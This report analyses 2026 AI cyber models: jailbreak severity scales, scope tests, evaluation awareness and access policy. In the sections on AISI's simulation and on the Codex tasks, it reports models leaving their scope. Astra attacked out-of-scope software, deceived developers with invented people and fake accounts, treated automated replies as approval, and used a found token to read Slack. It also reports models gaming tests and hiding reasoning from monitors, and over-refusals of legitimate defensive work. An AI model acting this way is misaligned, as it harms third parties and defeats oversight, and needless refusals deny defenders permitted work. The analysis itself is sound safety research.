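### Anthropic's severity scale

The word "jailbreak" can describe a prompt that gets a model to repeat a textbook or one that gets it to write working browser exploits, so it doesn't indicate how serious a bypass is. Anthropic and the US government faced this problem in June, when a bypass of disputed importance led to the suspension of Fable 5. After the model returned, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) through CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium) and CJS-3 (high) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic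 intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below it.

The level depends on four scores:

| Axis | What it measures | When the score is low |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Existing tools can do the same, or an expert has to separate good outputs from bad ones |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability |
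| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | The attacker has to do much of the work |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

Adding the scores gives a provisional level. Reviewers can raise it, for example if the developer has no quick fix, but they can't lower it. A jailbreak with zero capability gain is CJS-0 regardless of its scores on the other axes.

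Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used Java logging software. If a jailbreak had led a model to find the flaw in December 2021, when it became public and no other tool could find it, Anthropic would have rated the jailbreak as more severe. If the same jailbreak produced the same finding today, it would be CJS-0, because every scanner already detects Log4Shell and the finding would give an attacker nothing new.

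This is a sensible way to decide which jailbreaks to fix first, but it means ratings need to be dated. They can also become too low if a developer puts a much stronger model behind the same safeguards, because a technique that once produced routine work might then produce something dangerous.

Anthropic also has a stake in how the scale works. It says weaker models could reproduce the results of the bypass that got Fable 5 suspended, so the bypass would probably rate CJS-0 or close to it. The company worked on the draft with its Glasswing partners and asked for criticism, but a government might reasonably want someone other than the developer to measure the capability gain.

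A jailbreak can score zero for discoverability because the person who reported it is keeping it secret, even though a criminal might find the same technique independently. The scale also doesn't help with an agent that leaves its scope without anyone tricking it, so that case requires a scope test.

### The ExploitGym Honeypot

A honeypot is a decoy that looks worth attacking. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built one into ExploitGym, the benchmark its agents were working on during the breach. For some of the hardest problems, it planted a second hidden string in the surrounding test infrastructure, which wasn't part of the assignment. Breaking into that infrastructure takes about as much effort as solving one of ExploitGym's easier problems, so an agent that keeps failing at its assigned problem has a much easier target outside its scope.

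OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber went out of scope in 5.51% of runs. Its successor, GPT-6 Cyber, did so in 0.07% of runs, and in none when OpenAI added safety instructions meant for deployment, according to Help Net Security.

At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra also never attacked the decoys, while GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on them in 55.4% of runs. OpenAI reported 48% for Sol in its launch announcement, perhaps because that figure covers other settings. Astra left the decoys alone even though it solved only 1.3% of the assigned problems.

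Sol's 55.4% is ten times the rate for GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built from Sol. The specialist training might have made the model more careful, but OpenAI may also have used different problems or settings in the two comparisons. It is safer to compare Sol with Astra, and the two Cyber models with each other.

OpenAI acknowledges that the test covers only two planted services during unusually difficult exercises, and that a result of zero doesn't prove Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere.

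### AISI's simulated supply-chain attacks

AISI gave a pre-release version of Astra a different opportunity to leave its scope, through a supply-chain attack. Such an attack compromises software in order to reach the people who install it. AISI based the test on recent cases in which agents had tried this on real open-source projects. It told the model to solve a difficult security challenge, let it discover internet access that seemed to have been left on by accident, and indicated that earlier attempts had failed. Everything was simulated, with other language models writing the results of the agent's commands. Astra's cyber classifiers were off.

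GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, though AISI ran fewer tests of GPT-5.5. Astra invented people to deceive the simulated developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* adds that Astra sometimes concluded that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, reasoning that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

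Clearer instructions made this behaviour much less common. In OpenAI's system card, Astra showed it in 60 of 499 runs (about 12%) when the scope didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when the scope ruled out internet access more explicitly. AISI published a higher figure than the 12%, 29.2%, later that month, possibly because it had added runs or changed how it counted them. Either way, the model sometimes attacked targets that its instructions had excluded.

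Astra often asked for permission first, which GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told Astra to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even after recognizing that the reply was probably automated. A firm that runs agents overnight can avoid this failure by setting its harness to answer "no" to any request to leave the scope when nobody is awake to consider it.

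### Why Astra did well on one test and badly on the other

The two tests rank Sol and Astra in opposite orders:

| | ExploitGym Honeypot | AISI's simulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who ran it | OpenAI | AISI |
| Out-of-scope target | Two planted services near the assigned problem | Simulated open-source projects on the internet |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.4% | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 29.2% |

Both results can be true because how often a model leaves its scope depends on the target, the instructions and what the model has learned about similar situations. Astra may have learned not to break into the infrastructure around a test without learning to leave other people's software alone.

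Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, suspects something like this. Transformer, a publication about AI, quotes him as saying that the fall from a high rate to nearly zero looks like "whack-a-mole", with OpenAI fixing specific behaviours rather than the motives behind them. OpenAI partly addresses this concern in its system card, saying that it didn't build honeypot training environments to target this test, although its training penalizes cheating and unauthorized actions in other tasks.

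Two more tests, which OpenAI built after Astra's training finished, give some evidence that the training carried over to new situations. In one, Codex's automatic reviewer has just denied an action. Sol tried to get around the denial in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying something similar, and Astra never did. In the other, the agent meets a warning such as an "access denied" message. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. These results make it unlikely that OpenAI fixed only the honeypot behaviour. But in both tests the agent meets an explicit barrier, whereas in AISI's original version it had to infer that an open connection was off limits.

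Astra's greater ability may explain part of AISI's result. Getting malicious code into a project takes many steps, so Astra may finish attacks that Sol would start but not complete. Ability probably doesn't explain all of it, because AISI found that Astra engaged in any kind of unsanctioned attack activity more often than the older models did.

For ordinary work, a third OpenAI test is more informative than either of these. The company took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given Codex, had Sol and Astra each continue them in a simulation, and used a monitoring model to flag bad behaviour. Astra received 34 flags for behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to and Sol received 73, but Astra received more flags for searching for credentials. In one case, when a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, it found a service's secret token and used it without asking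 to read messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. An agent that does this while debugging might well try the payment processor's key during a penetration test.

### Counting rare violations

A rate of 0.07% looks negligible for one run, but a testing firm may run its agent many times. If each run has an independent 0.07% chance of a violation, the chance of at least one in 1,000 runs is

1 − 0.9993¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.50,

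or about even. A provider whose customers make 100,000 such runs should expect around 70 violations.

A test with no violations still leaves room for a real risk. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. For small *p*, this gives

*p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

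Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it gives a 95% upper bound on the true rate:

| Clean test runs | 95% upper bound on the rate | Chance of a violation in 1,000 later runs, at that bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3% | Nearly 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 26% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3% |

To show with 95% confidence that a model violates its limits in less than 0.07% of runs, a developer would need nearly 4,300 test runs without a violation.

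The rule also helps in assessing OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Cyber's violations disappeared with the deployment instructions. If the 0.07% rate is simply violations divided by runs, it implies at least about 1,300 runs, since one violation in 1,000 would already be 0.1%. Suppose OpenAI saw one violation in 1,400 runs without the instructions and none in 1,400 with them. Even if the instructions had no effect, the second set would have no violations about 37% of the time, so samples of that size would be poor evidence that the instructions helped. GPT-5.6-Cyber's 5.51% rate would produce about 77 violations in 1,400 runs, so the improvement over that model is far too large to be due to chance.

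AISI's count of 2 in 500 is similarly imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05% to 1.4%, so the true rate could be lower than GPT-6 Cyber's 0.07% or about 20 times that.

All of this assumes that runs are independent and that the test resembles the work that matters, and neither assumption is safe. In the Hugging Face breach, agents shared what they had learned, so one agent's violation made others more likely. Violations can also cluster in one type of job. An average rate of 0.07% could come from a small risk on every job, or from a 70% risk on one job in a thousand and no risk on the rest. In the second case, a firm that specializes in the risky jobs would see violations on most of them.

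The arithmetic is a good reason to keep the other limits in place. If an agent tries to attack someone else once in 1,400 runs, a firewall that allows traffic only to the ticket shop's permitted addresses will usually block the attempt and log it.

### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes scope tests hard to interpret because the model may behave differently when it believes the targets are real.

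Developers usually measure a model's awareness of being tested by searching its written reasoning for comments about tests or graders. In the simulation based on Codex tasks, such comments appeared in 9.6% of Astra's runs, 2.8% of Sol's and 0.76% of the original work. OpenAI also paired each of Astra's simulated runs with the original and asked Sol to pick the real one. Sol mistook the simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time. Random guessing would give 50%, so the simulation was fairly realistic. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

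Artificial scenarios are easier to recognize as tests. Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, found that Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, partly because the testing lasted only three days.

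Evaluation awareness could make the honeypot result look too good, because an agent that spots a decoy may leave it alone if it expects to be watched. OpenAI checked for this and found that Astra's comments on the test were mostly about whether the task was intentionally impossible, whereas Sol also reasoned about the decoy. It therefore appears that Astra had not simply recognized the decoy.

But Astra's written reasoning is a less reliable guide than an older model's. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports on a test in which OpenAI told models to change how they reasoned. For reasoning of moderate length, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. Astra also sometimes wrote much less when OpenAI told it that someone was monitoring its reasoning. A model with this much control over its reasoning might recognize a test without mentioning it. OpenAI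 found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text, but it calls the decline in what monitors can learn a serious trend.

In AISI's test, awareness of being tested could have made the model look worse than it is. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it was rightly confident that nobody could be hurt, the 29.2% would be much weaker evidence of how it would act on real systems. AISI treats this as the main limitation of its results and was running further experiments on it when OpenAI published the system card.

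This explanation should not reassure operators much. In earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they acted. An agent that is willing to attack anything it judges to be fake can cause real damage when it is wrong, and a neglected company server can look much like a test network.

Evaluation awareness seems to be a growing problem. OpenAI said in a statement quoted by thezvi that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra. More realistic tests should help. Evaluators could also tell the model in some runs that the systems are real and in others that they are simulated, then compare the results. If the model behaves the same way in both, its beliefs about the test probably affect its behavior less.

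### Few independent checks

OpenAI designed, ran and scored the honeypot test and published the results. News reports repeat OpenAI's figures without confirming them. No outside evaluator appears to have published a repeat of the test. ExploitGym is an academic benchmark, so other researchers could build their own version, but they would need a model that doesn't refuse the work, as well as permission to run it without classifiers. Few people outside the developers and government institutes can get both.

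AISI is independent of OpenAI, which makes its result more valuable, but nobody seems to have repeated its test either. One simulation, in which other language models simulated the internet, is not enough to establish a rate. A second institute could run the same scenarios with a different simulator to find out how much the 29.2% figure depends on AISI's set-up.

Developers could make such checks easier by publishing, with every percentage, the number of runs, the instructions the model received and what they counted as a violation. Without these, a reader can't calculate a confidence interval or work out why one source gives 12% and another 29.2%. Developers could also let an outside group write a scope test after training ends and keep its details private until the results are published, so that nobody could train the model to pass it.

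Internal tests can still affect what a developer does. OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own testing. According to Eastern Eye, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorization, or for telling users accurately what it had done.

Tests based on past incidents can't reliably find new kinds of failure. AISI learned a lot by recreating known attacks and thinks it can expand the method considerably. But it calls the search for failures that no earlier model has shown "an urgent and open technical question".

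A testing firm can check the agent it uses by building a copy of a typical client's network, planting a few decoy keys and servers outside the written scope, and running the agent with its normal harness and instructions. If 300 runs produced no violations, the firm could say with 95% confidence, by the rule of three, that the violation rate on that network is below about 1%. The firm should repeat the test whenever the provider changes the model, because the old results may no longer apply.

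## Weighing protection against lost defensive work

A developer can usually make a security agent safer by letting it do less or letting fewer people use it. These limits also prevent some defensive work, such as analysing a suspicious file or confirming a flaw. Whether a limit is worthwhile depends on how much of this work it prevents and how long it keeps attackers from getting the same ability elsewhere.

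### Blocked requests and waiting times

*I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Graham Helton, 2026) describes a fairly ordinary request that Claude Code refused in April. Helton had asked for help finding interesting patterns in the new configuration options for git hooks, which are scripts that the version-control program git runs automatically at certain points. The error message directed him to a verification form and suggested trying an older model. An attacker can hide commands in a git hook, so the topic is related to hacking, but programmers read about such options all the time.

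Anthropic's safeguards stopped Helton's harmless research before he was a verified user. Anthropic approved him for dual-use work a few days after he applied. The approval excluded ransomware, but he reports that Claude Code still wrote some for him. One person's experience can't show how common either mistake is, and Anthropic has since divided the programme into tiers.

Waiting a few days can do harm in an emergency. Peter Haigh of the NCSC advises organizations to patch vulnerabilities within hours, according to Help Net Security. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Red Team Access within two weeks but currently takes longer. An organization that applies when an attack begins will probably get its answer too late, so it has to apply beforehand for work it may never need to do.

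The clearest figures on refusals concern work that involves exploits. In OpenAI's August test, the model offered to approved defenders under Daybreak Blue completed only 2% of advanced security requests. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra with Blue, refused every task in the RemoteExploitBench benchmark, while GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of them. Defenders can often fix a flaw without an exploit, but a working exploit is the most convincing proof that the flaw is serious, and a team with hundreds of reported flaws needs to know which to fix first.

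OpenAI ran both tests on its own products. The tests cover the most dangerous kind of legitimate work, but they don't measure how often a model refuses to analyse malware or read logs. Anthropic warns that its general models may interrupt malware analysis, but a team can't use that warning to estimate how many files it will have to analyse by hand.

### The dispute over Daybreak Blue sessions

In late October 2026, OpenAI emailed Daybreak Blue users that it would start training its models on their sessions on 29 November. *OpenAI trainiert mit Daybreak-Blue-Sitzungen* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that this applied to personal accounts, even those with the training setting switched off. Before that date, all individual Blue users were exempt because OpenAI requires them to turn on extra account security, which automatically switches that setting off. Business customers kept their exemption.

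OpenAI said it wanted the data to improve its safeguards against misuse. That is plausible, because real examples of defensive work could help it build classifiers that block less of that work. But a session can contain a flaw that the software's maker hasn't fixed yet, or a client's private code. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenará sus IA con chats de expertos en ciberseguridad* (2026) notes that OpenAI hadn't explained whether it would filter out unfixed flaws, how long it would keep the sessions or whether people would read them. A model probably wouldn't repeat a flaw it saw in a single session, but a researcher who promised to keep the flaw secret has no way to verify that.

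After complaints, OpenAI promised a way to opt out. The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, reports that the company later confirmed customers could keep opting out.

The same email ended individuals' API access to Blue from 20 November, and both changes affected people who work alone. Their keys would still work, but with the usual refusals. They could still use Blue through Codex, but anyone whose own harness relied on the API would need a business account.

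### Saxe's case for wide release

Security researcher Joshua Saxe argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) that restrictions like these make everyone less safe. He wants developers to make their best AI hacking abilities widely available through hosted models, with monitoring, abuse detection and rapid response to misuse.

Saxe argues that defenders far outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and control the software under attack, so they can check it before release. In his view, a skilled, well-funded team can already break into any organization it wants, so it gains less from a better model than defenders do. He also thinks attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on a service whose staff watch for them and can block them. They can instead use open-weight models, which he estimates are only a few months behind, and retrain them for attacks.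 If he is right, restrictions on hosted models mostly affect defenders.

The weakest part of this argument is the claim about monitored services. GTG-1002, the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign, ran its attacks through Claude Code, and NCSC expects most threat groups to use or repurpose both commercial and open-source models. Monitoring exposed GTG-1002 only after the group had broken into several organizations. Wide release might also make monitoring harder, because a penetration test from an unknown account stands out only if such tests are restricted to vetted firms.

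The number of defenders may also matter less than Saxe suggests. He says attackers get into most networks through weaknesses such as exposed administration pages, missing multi-factor authentication and old software with known flaws. Defenders could have fixed most of these years ago with ordinary tools, but many didn't, and it isn't obvious that a better model would change that.

On 1 July, Saxe wrote that AI had mostly helped attackers with techniques they already used. That was a fair claim at the time, but it is less clear now. *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel vulnerabilities*, published by ITPro, cites Google figures from October showing that monthly vulnerability disclosures had more than doubled since the start of the year and that exploited vulnerabilities had followed a similar trend. The figures don't show how much of the increase AI caused,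 and some of the extra disclosures are good news because they come from defenders.

Saxe's argument also covers only misuse. An honest defender's agent can still attack the wrong company by accident, and wide release would put permissive agents into many organizations that have never built a proper sandbox.

### What restricted access has produced

Developers defend restricted access as a head start, during which trusted defenders can find and fix flaws before attackers have an equally good model.

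Firefox is the best example so far of the defensive work these models can do. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had shared only with partners, helped Mozilla find and patch 271 vulnerabilities, according to Dataconomy. GPT-6 Cyber later found 81 more that Mozilla rated high severity, and showed that 30 known issues were worse than reported. OpenAI gave Mozilla proposed patches and tests that reproduced the flaws. Brian Grinstead, a Firefox engineer quoted by Help Net Security, says the model also identified improvements to the browser's architecture.

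The second batch of flaws also shows that a head start gives defenders only limited protection. Mozilla had already used several generations of leading models to harden Firefox, and a stronger model still found 81 serious flaws. With each new model, defenders may again have to find and fix flaws before attackers can use them.

The Linux kernel results are larger but less complete. OpenAI's researchers developed exploits for 948 vulnerabilities, 588 of them previously unknown, according to International Business Times Australia. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports that the search cost $1.2 million, or less than $1,300 for each working exploit. An attacker with the same model could presumably pay a similar price.

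Reports differ on how many of the kernel flaws still need fixing. The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, says the owners of the affected software had patched everything. ETV Bharat reports that OpenAI had disclosed 304 critical findings with candidate patches while work on other fixes continued. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, wrote on 8 November that fixes were now arriving faster than new reports, but added that this "sounds lovely if true".

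Public agencies have had useful results too. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes how two European Union cyber bodies reviewed 27 software projects using models from OpenAI and others. Maintainers assessed 88 of the possible flaws and confirmed 95% as genuine, so they spent little time on false reports. OpenAI's models also helped Poland's CERT Polska find six flaws in the software that runs MikroTik routers. MikroTik's fixes stopped attacks that the agency had already observed, which suggests that attackers had found flaws there before the defenders did.

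Most of these accounts come from OpenAI, though Mozilla's severity ratings carry more weight because Mozilla had to fix the code. The accounts are good evidence that the models help defenders, but weaker evidence for keeping the models from everyone else, because Mozilla could have found the same flaws with a model that anyone could use. The restriction added time in which attackers couldn't run the same search.

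### How long the head start lasts

Open-weight models limit that time. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best of them trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

AISI gave the models 70 tasks, ranging from exercises for technical people without security training to problems for experts. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June, did about as well on them as the best closed models from February. On The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack on a company network, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than separate tasks.

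The open-weight model, GLM-5.2, was also cheaper. A full-length run on a simulated network cost an estimated $46, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.5. Safeguards hardly slowed AISI's tests of the open-weight models.

The lag may be longer for the abilities that developers most want to restrict. The newest closed models in AISI's comparison were from February, before the large improvements that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April. AISI warns that the comparison doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat those improvements. Later in July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, performed significantly below the newest closed models on cyber tests, though The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it beat GLM-5.2. An open-weight model can therefore be a few months behind on general security tasks and much further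 behind at writing difficult exploits.

Haigh expects open-weight models comparable to Astra during 2027. If their lag stayed within AISI's range of four to seven months, they would match GPT-6 Astra, released in September, between January and April, and GPT-6 Cyber between March and June. Kimi K3's results are a reason to expect later dates, but a security team would be unwise to count on that delay.

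A temporary restriction helps only if defenders patch flaws, and users install the patches, before attackers get a comparable model. Suppose a restricted model finds 1,000 serious flaws. Software makers fix 150 a month, and users need another month to install each batch. If attackers get an equally good open-weight model after four months, users will have installed 450 fixes, leaving 550 flaws open. If attackers get it after six months, 250 will remain open. Doubling the repair rate to 300 a month would help more than those two extra months, leaving only 100 flaws open after four months.

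The same example can test Saxe's proposal. Assume that wide release brings in enough defenders to double the number of fixes to 300 a month, and that attackers get the open-weight model at the start of month 5:

| Flaws open at the start of month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restricted model | 1,000 | 1,000 | 850 | 700 | 550 | 400 | 250 | 100 |
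| Wide release | 1,000 | 1,000 | 700 | 400 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A flaw-month is one flaw open during one month in which attackers can use a model good enough to find it. If the restriction works perfectly, attackers get 550 + 400 + 250 + 100 = 1,300 flaw-months. With wide release, they get up to 3,100 in the first four months if nothing stops them from using the hosted model, and 100 from month 5 onwards. Wide release gives attackers fewer flaw-months than a perfect restriction if monitoring prevents more than about 61% of that early use, since 0.39 × 3,100 + 100 is roughly 1,300.

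If wide release didn't speed up repairs at all, restricting the model would be the better choice no matter how good the monitoring was. This could easily happen in a project whose few maintainers already have more reports than they can handle. The disagreement between Saxe and the developers therefore depends heavily on how much faster defenders would fix flaws if everyone had the model and how much monitoring would reduce misuse, both of which are hard to measure.

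The example also shows that the restriction is worth keeping only until attackers have an equally capable open-weight model. After that, refusing honest defenders the hosted model blocks as much defensive work as before and protects very little.

### Who gets the head start

Differential access means giving defenders an ability earlier than attackers, or on easier terms. A developer has to choose which defenders get access, and large companies are easier to vet. O’Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, accepts restricted access as a practical response but points out that these companies depend on open-source projects without corporate security budgets. Independent maintainers may then have to deal with the output of vulnerability-discovery tools they can't use themselves.

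Suppose a volunteer maintains a small file-compression program that thousands of companies build into their products. She can apply for Blue but not Red, so the model will probably refuse to confirm whether a reported flaw is exploitable. She also lacks API access to Blue, so she can't easily have it check every code change automatically. A bank that uses her program may have Red and test its own software thoroughly, but any flaw she missed will still be in the program it runs.

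OpenAI has responded mostly with money and services. It is backing a $1 billion programme to subsidize access for government agencies and essential services with limited resources, and it uses some of its computing power to find and patch flaws in open-source code for free. The volunteer may receive a finished patch, but she still can't choose which code is searched first or repeat the search after her next release.

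OpenAI's action plan bases access on trust, mission need and "defensive impact". A maintainer whose code runs in thousands of products should rank above many companies on defensive impact. An open-source foundation could help its maintainers get access by vouching for them and holding the organizational account on their behalf.

Helton compares verification with the checks banks make on customers. A bank confirms a customer's identity, learns what the customer's normal activity looks like and examines risky customers more closely. American law also makes banks liable for some of what malicious customers do with the money. AI developers have no equally clear duty, and Helton leaves open whether their checks would protect them in court, especially if the checks don't work. Stricter liability would probably lead to better checks, but it would also give developers a reason to turn away anyone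 with unusual paperwork, including many volunteers.

Access also differs between countries. OpenAI has given its cyber models to NATO, the EU's cyber agency ENISA and the national cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland. Ukraine uses Daybreak to protect civilian infrastructure. In Britain, the NCSC's Chichester says the government is finding flaws that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to find, according to Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*.

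A country without access still benefits when Mozilla fixes Firefox, because anyone can install the update. It gets no such help with software that only its own institutions use, such as a tax system written by a local company. A government with early access could also keep some of the flaws it finds secret and use them for spying, and other countries could not easily tell. Even friendly countries can lose access suddenly, as they did when Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June.

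Governments and companies that can't get American models may choose Chinese open-weight ones. Saxe considers this a greater danger than misuse, because those models would then run commands on servers throughout democracies. He therefore wants American developers to release stronger open-weight models too, though he admits that attackers would benefit. This is much riskier than giving wide access to a hosted model, because a developer can't recall downloaded copies if Saxe is wrong.

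### A hospital chooses an agent

Suppose a hospital has a security team of four and expects to give an agent 100 jobs a month. Sixty involve reading logs and planning patches, 30 involve analysing suspicious files, and ten involve checking whether a reported flaw in the patient-records system is exploitable. The team has three options:

| | General hosted model | Vetted defensive tier | Unrestricted open-weight model |
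| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocked work | Some file analysis and nearly all exploit checks | Less file analysis, but still most exploit checks | Almost none, though a weaker model may fail at some jobs |
| Oversight | The provider's classifiers and monitoring, plus the hospital's own controls | The same, with a verified customer and fewer refusals | Only what the hospital sets up |
| Exposure to unsanctioned action | Lowest, because the model refuses many steps of an attack | Somewhat higher | Probably highest, because no provider is watching |

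The vetted tier is the best choice for the first 90 jobs. It should reduce interruptions to file analysis, and a business account avoids the dispute over training on personal sessions. The hospital should apply before it has an incident.

The tier doesn't help much with the ten exploit checks, and a specialist model may not solve the problem. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber not to look for weak points in production systems, the systems a hospital most wants to check. The team could build a copy of the records system and hire an approved partner to test it.

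An open-weight model would do the checks without requiring the team to prove its identity, and patient data would never leave the building. But only the hospital's own sandbox and permission rules would limit the agent. If it moved from the records system to the network that controls infusion pumps, nobody outside the hospital would notice. Even a scan can crash old medical equipment.

Suppose such an agent left its scope in 1% of jobs, independently each time. The chance of at least one violation in a month would be about 63% if it did all 100 jobs (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and about 10% if it did only the ten exploit checks. A team that wants an open-weight model should therefore use it only for work the hosted model refuses, and run it on a machine with no connection to the hospital's network.

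The hospital may not need all ten checks. If the records system's maker has already released a patch, the team can install it without first proving that an attacker could use the flaw. Blocking exploit work therefore hinders the hospital much less than it hinders a penetration-testing firm, whose clients pay for that proof.
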